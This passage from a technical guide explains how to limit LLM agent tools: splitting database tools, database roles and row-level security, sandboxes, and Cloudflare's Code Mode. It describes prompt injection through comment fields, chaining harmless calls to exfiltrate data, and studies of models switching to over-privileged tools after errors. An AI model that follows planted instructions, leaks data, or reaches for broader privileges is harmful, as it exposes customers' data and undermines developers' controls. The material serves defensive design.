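The closest test of splitting `run_sql` is BridgeScope, a set of database tools from Weng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba. It replaces a single `execute_sql` tool with one tool per type of statement, such as `select`, `insert` and `update`. Other tools look up table structures, find sample values in a column, and begin, commit or roll back a transaction.

BridgeScope gives a user's agent only the tools that the user's database permissions justify. Let *P*ᵤ be the set of pairs (*a*, *o*) such that user *u* may perform action *a* on object *o*, for instance SELECT on the orders table. The agent receives the tool for *a* only if

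(*a*, *o*) ∈ *P*ᵤ for at least one *o*

A user with read-only access gets an agent without an `insert` tool. Each table's description also states what the user may do with that table. Each tool checks the objects in a statement before running it.

Weng and colleagues, in *BridgeScope*, compared this with a baseline that had `execute_sql` and a tool for looking up the database's structure. They used GPT-4o and Claude 4 on 300 tasks, half of them reads and half writes. Both designs completed about the same share of tasks. These are the average tokens per task:

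| User and task | GPT-4o, BridgeScope | GPT-4o, `execute_sql` | Claude 4, BridgeScope | Claude 4, `execute_sql` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator, read | 7,359 | 7,282 | 10,102 | 9,803 |
| Administrator, write | 6,543 | 6,746 | 14,652 | 15,111 |
| Read-only user, write | 3,072 | 6,391 | 2,194 | 12,109 |
| User without access to the tables, read | 3,585 | 5,124 | 4,515 | 6,496 |
| User without access to the tables, write | 3,292 | 5,091 | 4,632 | 7,093 |

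Splitting the tool made almost no difference in the first two rows, where the user was allowed to do the task. The savings of 30% to 82% come from the last three rows, where the task was impossible. An agent without an `insert` tool gives up at once, while an agent with `execute_sql` writes the statement, sends it and learns from the error that it can't do the task. The headline claim of up to 80% fewer tokens therefore applies only to requests that the agent should turn down.

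Splitting did improve how agents handled transactions. Agents with separate transaction tools nearly always started a transaction when a task needed one, while agents with `execute_sql` rarely did. BridgeScope also comes with its own prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

BridgeScope only partly reduces the security risk. Its `select` tool still accepts any SELECT statement, so it has the same risks as a read-only `run_sql`. The study shows that splitting a database tool by statement type doesn't make the agent worse at its job. The study doesn't test tools as narrow as `get_order`.

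*MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of tools more systematically. It has 81 tasks in nine fields, such as smart homes and warehouses, and offers the same functions in four ways. Nine models that run on local hardware, each with at most about 21 billion parameters, made 8,748 runs in total.

| Tools offered | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs without any tool call |
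|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10, one per operation | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4, one per kind of task | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2, one to read and one to write | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1, for everything | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

The four-tool design did best, and this held for eight of the nine models. The result supports Anthropic's advice to write a few tools for whole jobs. The single tool did worst, partly because models often reported that they had finished without calling it. But that tool takes an `action` argument with a fixed set of operations, like the shop's hypothetical `order_action`, rather than a string of SQL. A model that struggles with an unfamiliar `action` argument might do better with a familiar language like SQL. Paschalides and colleagues also point out that large cloud models can often work without a carefully designed interface, so the differences may be smaller for the models most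 companies use.

*Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) tested agents on fixing Android apps that no longer compile. Some agents had a general shell, and others had tools that wrap particular shell commands, the narrowest being `run_build`. Results improved as the tools became more specific. Models seemed to know which commands they needed but had trouble putting them in order. *TheMCPCompany* similarly found that agents did better with task-specific tools than with a general web browser, even when they had to search for the tools.

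The evidence on usefulness is mixed, and the effect depends on what replaces the general tool. A few well-chosen tools for known jobs seem to help, or at least do no harm, but dozens of tiny ones can make an agent less useful.

None of these comparisons reliably shows how often attacks succeed when the same agent does the same tasks with a general tool and with narrow ones. Weng and colleagues report that BridgeScope stopped every forbidden operation they tried, but they publish no other security results. Rai comes closest with a small exploratory study, which found that a planted tool description could completely steer a language model that selects tools for the agent. That weakness comes with large tool libraries, so a shop with three fixed tools doesn't have it. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) argues that generated programs allow attacks that fixed-schema calls rule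 out, for instance when one tool's result flows straight into code that runs. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks on coding agents succeeded less often than attacks on agents with specialised tools, but the tasks were different, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the tools.

The case for splitting therefore rests mainly on what the tools can reach, which a developer can work out from the code.

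### Free text inside a narrow tool

Many narrow tools need some free text. If the shop adds a `comment` field to `open_return`, a parameterised query will store whatever the customer writes without running it. But a second agent that sorts returns for the warehouse will read the comment, and a prompt injection hidden there might steer that agent instead of the first.

Text is more dangerous when the handler passes it to a shell, as bytebot's file-writing tool did. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested agents that had only single-purpose tools, such as one that checks whether another computer responds, and found that these agents could still be vulnerable to command and argument injection.

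For each text field, developers should find out who or what will read it next. A field that only a person reads on a screen is fairly safe. If an interpreter reads it, the handler needs to pass the text through an argument array or a placeholder. If another model reads it, the risk depends on that model's tools as much as on the first model's.

### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

An attacker can also combine individually harmless calls into an attack, as in the ransomware example that Kurakin and colleagues cite. *STAC* (2025) uses a language model to design chains of two to six calls in which every call except the last must look harmless by itself. *AgentLAB* (2026) automates the whole process. One model splits a malicious goal into harmless-looking calls, a verifier checks that they work in the target environment, and another model writes a prompt for each call and rewrites it when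 progress stalls.

Suppose the shop adds a tool called `send_email`, which takes a recipient and a text. Reading a customer's orders and sending an email are both routine, but together they let an attacker who plants instructions in text the agent reads make it email a customer's order history to a stranger. A check that looks at one call at a time won't catch this unless it flags the address as suspicious.

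Reviewing every sequence of tool calls by hand soon becomes impossible, because *n* tools allow *n*ᵏ sequences of *k* calls. Three tools allow 729 sequences of six calls, and twenty tools allow 64 million.

It is more practical for developers to follow the data, marking which tools supply each part of Willison's "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out). If an agent has all three, removing one blocks this route for stealing data. Here the fix is simple, because `send_email` doesn't need a recipient argument. The handler can take the address from the customer's account, just as `get_order` takes her ID from the session. The worst an attacker can then do is email a customer her own orders.

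A limit in ordinary code helps against sequences that repeat one harmful call, such as the three unwanted returns. The shop could allow one return per conversation and send any further return requests to its staff.

### A general tool beside the narrow ones

Developers who are nervous about the 30 leftover queries may be tempted to keep `run_sql` as a backup. This undoes most of the work. If *I*₃ is the set of operations that the three narrow tools can express and *I*ₛ is everything `run_sql` can express, the agent's reachable operations are

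*R* = (*I*₃ ∪ *I*ₛ) ∩ *P*

With a full login, that is the same set as before the split. An attacker simply asks for the general tool.

Models also choose broader tools when no attacker is involved. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any one of which could do the job. They made the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and counted how often a model used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones.

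Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The small model Qwen3-8B reached 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The better models used higher-privilege tools more often after errors. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying a single lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. Similarly, if a shop's `get_order` tool times out, its agent could switch to `run_sql`.

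Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce the use of unnecessarily powerful tools. Teaching the small model Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests cut its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the user's request was legitimate, so the model had nothing to refuse. Training aimed at privileges worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's use of these tools to 27.0%.

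An easier measure is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran the same 544 tasks on eight models and put each tool's privilege class and cost in its description. This reduced unnecessary choices of more privileged tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. The best configuration, which also instructed the model to use the least privilege, completed 51.1% of tasks without a risky tool, up from 18.8%. The paper recommends using the method in addition to enforcement, not instead of it.

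The shop should therefore remove `run_sql` from the support agent's tools. If the staff need it for their sales questions, it belongs to a separate agent that has its own login and that no customer can message.

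## Keeping a general tool and limiting what it can reach

The shop's sales agent needs `run_sql` because nobody can list the staff's questions in advance, and its coding agent needs a shell for much the same reason. Developers can let such tools accept any string and have the system beneath the interpreter block operations that the agent shouldn't perform. In the formula *R* = *I* ∩ *P*, this leaves the interface *I* as broad as the whole language and shrinks *P*, the operations that the tool's authority permits.

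### Checking the operation instead of the text

A permission check avoids a weakness of filters, which have to predict what a string will do before it runs and can misinterpret it. PostgreSQL checks permissions after it has parsed the query and identified the tables it needs, so there is no second parser that could interpret the query differently. If the sales agent sends a query for supplier prices and its login may not read `supplier_prices`, the query fails, however the model wrote it.

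Operating systems work similarly. A program that displays a file has to open it through the operating system, which checks permissions at that moment. All the file-reading commands that the denylists in Chen and Lin's study missed have to open files this way.

In the earlier notation, a harmful command got past a denylist when *f*(*x*) ∉ *D*, so the outcome depended on how the filter read the string *x*. With a permission check, an operation *o* can succeed only if

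*o* ∈ *P*

This condition does not depend on the string or on how the filter reads it, but the developers still have to choose *P* well. The PocketOS agent's token permitted it to delete production storage, so a permission check could not have stopped the deletion.

### A dedicated database role

In PostgreSQL, a role is an account with its own permissions. When AWS announced in September 2026 that its keyword list was incomplete, it described a dedicated role with minimal privileges as the strongest protection, because the database then enforces the limit "regardless of what SQL reaches it". Its advice has three parts:

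- Don't connect as a superuser (an administrator with unlimited rights) or as the master user of a hosted database. These roles bypass row-level security, can read stored credentials and can end other users' sessions.
- If the agent only reads, grant it the right to connect and to use SELECT on the parts of the database it needs, and set the role's transactions to read-only.
- If the agent also writes, grant only the specific INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE privileges it needs, on specific tables.

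AWS recommends keeping the repaired keyword list as a second layer.

The grants are more reliable than the read-only setting. In PostgreSQL, a setting attached to a role is only the starting value for each session, and a query can change it, but it can't give the role a privilege on a table that another role owns.

Functions can also let a role do more than its own permissions allow. PostgreSQL normally lets every role call a newly created function, and a developer can mark a function to run with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's. If the shop's function for cancelling orders is marked this way, a role with only SELECT permission can still cancel orders by calling it. The developers should make sure the agent's role cannot call such functions.

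### Views and row-level security

Developers can give a role access to only part of a table, for example through a view, which is a stored query that other queries can use like a table. The shop could create a view that contains the date, product and price of each order but not the delivery address, and let the sales agent read only the view. Developers can also grant access to individual columns. In an example in PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the user Alice gets an error when she requests a whole table of user accounts, because she isn't allowed to see the passwords. When she requests only the permitted columns, she gets them for all three accounts.

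Row-level security limits the rows. Suppose ten regional managers use the sales agent, each responsible for 20,000 of the shop's 200,000 orders, and the orders table has a column with the manager's login name. The role `sales_reader` is for head office, which needs all the orders. The developers could write:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO sales_reader, regional_managers;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

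CREATE POLICY all_orders ON orders FOR SELECT TO sales_reader
  USING (true);

CREATE POLICY own_region ON orders FOR SELECT TO regional_managers
  USING (manager = current_user);
```

PostgreSQL checks the policy on each row before it applies the query's conditions, so those conditions can't be used to reveal hidden rows. The only exceptions are functions trusted not to leak information, which PostgreSQL may run before the policy check. Once row-level security is on, a role without a policy can't read any rows. The support agent's login would therefore need a policy too, or the agent would tell every customer that they have no orders.

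Now suppose the model writes this query:

`SELECT order_id, total FROM orders`

An administrator's login gets 200,000 rows, and so does `sales_reader`. The login of Anna, one of the regional managers, gets 20,000. Two other statements show how the administrator differs from `sales_reader`:

| Statement | Administrator | `sales_reader` | Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all orders | 200,000 rows | 200,000 rows | 20,000 rows |
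| Read supplier prices | Every price | Permission denied | Permission denied |
| Mark every order as cancelled | Changes 200,000 rows | Permission denied | Permission denied |

Row-level security can produce misleading answers because it hides rows without an error. If Anna asks for the shop's total sales last month, the query adds up only her region's orders, and the model may present the result as the total for the whole shop. Turning off PostgreSQL's `row_security` setting keeps the policies in place but makes any query fail if a policy would hide some of its results. PostgreSQL's documentation recommends this for backups, where missing rows could be disastrous. For the sales agent, it may be enough to state in the tool's description that the login sees only one region.

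Views can bypass the policies because PostgreSQL, by default, applies the view owner's permissions and policies to the underlying tables. A view that an administrator created may therefore show Anna all 200,000 orders unless the developers set it to use the permissions of whoever runs the query.

### One login for each user

Anna's policy depends on `current_user`, so the handler has to connect to the database as Anna. This is practical for ten managers but awkward for 50,000 customers. Websites often use a single login for all customers, store the current customer's number in a session setting, and have the policy read that setting. This is safe with `get_order` because the developers wrote its SQL, but with `run_sql` the model could write a query that changes the setting to another customer's number and then reads that customer's orders.

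A shared login that switches to Anna's role before each query has the same weakness, because the query can switch back. The database has to get her identity from the connection, which the query can't change.

### Time limits and disposable copies

A permitted query can still overload the database. For example, a query that pairs every order with every other order would produce 40 billion rows. A time limit would stop it, but PostgreSQL's own limit is another setting that a query can change, so the handler should also time each query and cancel any that takes too long.

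The agent can answer many sales questions from a copy of the database instead of the live one. The shop could make this copy every night on a separate server, leaving out names, addresses and delivery notes. If the agent damages the copy, the developers can replace it, and a slow query doesn't affect the website. Leaving out the delivery notes also keeps the agent from reading instructions that a customer has planted in one. But the data can be a day old, so the agent couldn't report how today's promotion is selling.

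### Permitted data can still leak

None of these limits stops the agent from misusing data it is allowed to read. If an attacker steers the model while Anna is using it, the agent can still fetch 20,000 orders through her login. PostgreSQL cannot control where the rows go next. If the agent also has a tool for sending email or fetching web addresses, the attacker may be able to get the orders out.

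Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* also warns that any set-up that allows outgoing network traffic can leak whatever a coding agent can read. The sales agent should therefore have no tool that sends data outside the company. The page that displays its answers shouldn't load images from outside addresses either, because an image's address can contain stolen data.

### Sandboxes for shell commands

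A shell tool normally runs with all the permissions of the developer who started the agent. A sandbox takes many of these permissions away from the agent's commands. Claude Code's sandbox relies on Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, or on bubblewrap, a sandboxing program for Linux. Anthropic documents these default limits:

- **Files.** Commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can read almost the entire computer, including files that contain credentials.
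- **Processes.** Every program that a command starts has the same limits. Commands also can't change the files from which Claude Code loads its own settings, which they could otherwise use to give themselves more permissions.
- **Network.** Commands have no direct connection. They have to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that compares the name of each site with an allowlist. This list is empty at first, and a person or the auto mode classifier normally decides about new sites.

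The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network limits, an attacker who steers the agent could make it send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Without file limits, the agent could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

The proxy checks a site's name but by default doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let attackers steal data, since anyone can have an account there.

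By default, a sandboxed command can read the shop's `.env` file, which is in the project folder and holds the database password. One sandbox rule can block every sandboxed program from reading that file, whereas the denylist blocked only six commands. But the rule doesn't apply to Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, which runs outside the sandbox, so the developers need a separate permission rule for that tool. The University of Vermont warns its staff in *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* that the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

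### What the 84% figure measures

In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Claude Code prompts less often because it can run sandboxed commands without asking.

Fewer prompts could reduce approval fatigue, but the 84% figure measures interruptions, not attacks or accidents. Anthropic writes that sandboxing "safely" reduces prompts but doesn't give a sample size or report how often the sandbox stopped something harmful.

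Some of the sandbox's exceptions also depend on the text of the command. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. If the user has a standing rule that allows the command, Claude Code approves the retry without a prompt. Users can list commands that always run outside the sandbox. If an entry covers a script in the project folder, Claude can edit the script and then run it with the user's full access. A setting turns off the retry, and developers can keep the list of exceptions short or empty.

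Sandboxes have also had flaws that let programs escape, and some users switch them off.

### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has stricter defaults. The table compares them, based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's documentation:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on a user's own machine | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project, temporary and added folders | Project and temporary folders |
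| Network for sandboxed commands | No sites allowed at first; new ones usually need approval | Off; commands that need it require approval |
| Windows without a Linux layer | No sandbox | Has its own sandbox |
| Cloud version | Virtual machine with a list of allowed sites | Container, offline by default once the agent starts |

A user who keeps the default settings therefore has a sandbox in Codex but not in Claude Code, which relies on approval prompts or the classifier. Codex also makes the project's `.git` folder read-only. This folder contains the project's history and can contain scripts that later run automatically outside the sandbox.

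Codex users can turn off both the sandbox and the approval prompts with one option, which can be shortened to `--yolo`. OpenAI requires the sandbox for its own use of Codex and limits the agent's network access. Its policy allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Credentials and workspaces

A sandbox has little effect on what a stolen or misused credential can do elsewhere. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the agent a credential that expires soon and permits only the current task. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted production storage with a token that worked only on the staging copy.

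It's better still if the agent never holds the real credential. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox contains a limited credential that works only with a proxy. When the agent uploads code, the proxy checks this credential and the requested action, for example whether the upload is going to the configured branch (a separate line of work within the project). If the checks pass, the proxy adds the real GitHub token and sends the request on. Anthropic chose this design so that code running in a compromised sandbox can't steal the token.

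Codex's cloud version first installs the software the project needs, with access to the network and the user's secrets. OpenAI then removes the secrets before the agent starts work.

A developer can also make the workspace temporary by copying the project into a virtual machine, which has its own operating system, and deleting the machine when the agent has finished. If the agent deletes the wrong folder there, the original is untouched. The shop's tests could use a database of invented data inside the same machine, so the password in `.env` wouldn't give access to anything valuable.

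However, the agent's code leaves the workspace, and an attacker may have made the agent add something harmful to it. A developer has to review the changes before running them on her own computer.

### Cloudflare's Code Mode

Some newer designs let the model write a whole program but give the program only a few functions for reaching the outside world. Cloudflare, a network and security company, calls its version Code Mode. Cloudflare engineer Luuk Hofman told InfoQ (2026) that his team tried converting MCP tools into a programming interface and asking the model to write code that uses it.

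Cloudflare's API has more than 2,500 endpoints, each of which performs some operation on a customer's account. Carey, in *Code Mode*, describes an MCP server that covers all of them with two tools, `search` and `execute`. Both tools take one string, called `code`, which contains a JavaScript function. With `search`, the model's program looks through the API's description and returns only the relevant endpoints. With `execute`, the program calls them. A call to `execute` works as follows:

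1. The model writes a program and sends it as the `code` argument.
2. The server runs the program in an isolate, a small sandbox inside a JavaScript engine. The isolate has no file system, and by default the program can't contact other sites by itself.
3. The program calls a function that the server supplies, `cloudflare.request()`, with a method and a path.
4. That function, which runs outside the isolate, adds the user's access token and sends the request to Cloudflare's API.
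5. If the token doesn't permit the operation, the request fails.
6. Otherwise, the program processes the response and can make further requests. At the end, it returns a result to the model.

In Carey's example, a user asks the agent to protect a website against attacks that flood it with traffic. The agent uses four tool calls to find the right endpoints, check which values one of them accepts and read the existing protection rules.

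The definitions of the two tools take up about 1,000 tokens. Carey compares this with 1.17 million for a server with one tool per endpoint, a reduction of 99.9%. That is the most favourable comparison. Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server*, a copy of the project's documentation, gives a figure of about 244,000 tokens for the one-per-endpoint tools if their definitions are as short as possible, which still makes the reduction a large one, at 99.6%. Few developers would load 2,500 tools at once, so a comparison with a tool search would be more useful.

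### Where Cloudflare enforces permission

Both of Cloudflare's tools are omnibus tools. With `execute`, the model can write any JavaScript, and the supplied function, `cloudflare.request()`, accepts any method and path. The isolate protects the server from the model's program, but it doesn't protect the customer's account, because a request that deletes a website's settings would go through `cloudflare.request()` like any other.

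The token protects the account because Cloudflare limits it to the permissions the user selects when connecting the server. If a program tries something else, the server returns an error that names the missing permission. A few endpoints return an empty list when a permission is missing, which the model could mistake for an empty account, so the server turns these responses into errors. A model could make the same mistake when PostgreSQL hides rows from it.

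Cloudflare's *Build a Code Mode MCP server* says that "Code execution does not replace authorization". It tells developers to check permissions in the functions that the program calls and to keep credentials out of the sandbox.

### Code Mode with the shop's three tools

Cloudflare also offers a version that puts a single tool, `code`, in front of an existing MCP server, and its example happens to contain a tool called `get_order`. The shop could use it with its three narrow tools. To find out how many parcels a customer has received this year, the model might write:

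```js
async () => {
  const orders = await codemode.list_my_orders({});
  return orders.filter(o => o.shipped_on >= "2026-01-01").length;
}
```

The program can contain loops, conditions and calculations, but it can affect the shop only through `get_order`, `list_my_orders` and `open_return`. The handlers' ownership checks apply even if an attacker dictates the program. The model receives only the number that the program returns, not the list of orders.

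Approvals and logging do become harder, because from outside every call is named `code`, just as every database call is named `run_sql`. One program could loop through a customer's orders and open a return for each, and Cloudflare's wrapper doesn't ask for approval of each call inside the program. The shop therefore has to put its confirmation button and its limit of one return per conversation in the `open_return` handler, so that they apply to every call, however the model makes it.

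A command line also lets an agent combine many operations, but Carey considers its attack surface much broader than that of an isolate. A shell starts with all the user's permissions and a sandbox has to remove some, while an isolate starts with almost none and the developer adds functions. If the developer forgets something, the shell may be too powerful, but the isolate will probably just lack a function. The isolate's design follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

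### Generality and authority

The generality of a tool's language and the authority behind it can vary separately:

| | Little authority | Much authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Typed arguments** | `get_order` with an ownership check | A tool that deletes any storage volume by its number |
| **General language** | Code Mode with the shop's three tools, or `run_sql` with Anna's login | `run_sql` with an administrator's login, or Cloudflare's `execute` with a full-access token |

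The tool for deleting volumes takes a single number and would pass every schema check, but one wrong call could destroy a company's data. Anna's `run_sql` accepts any SQL, but at worst it can reveal her region's orders or slow the database down.
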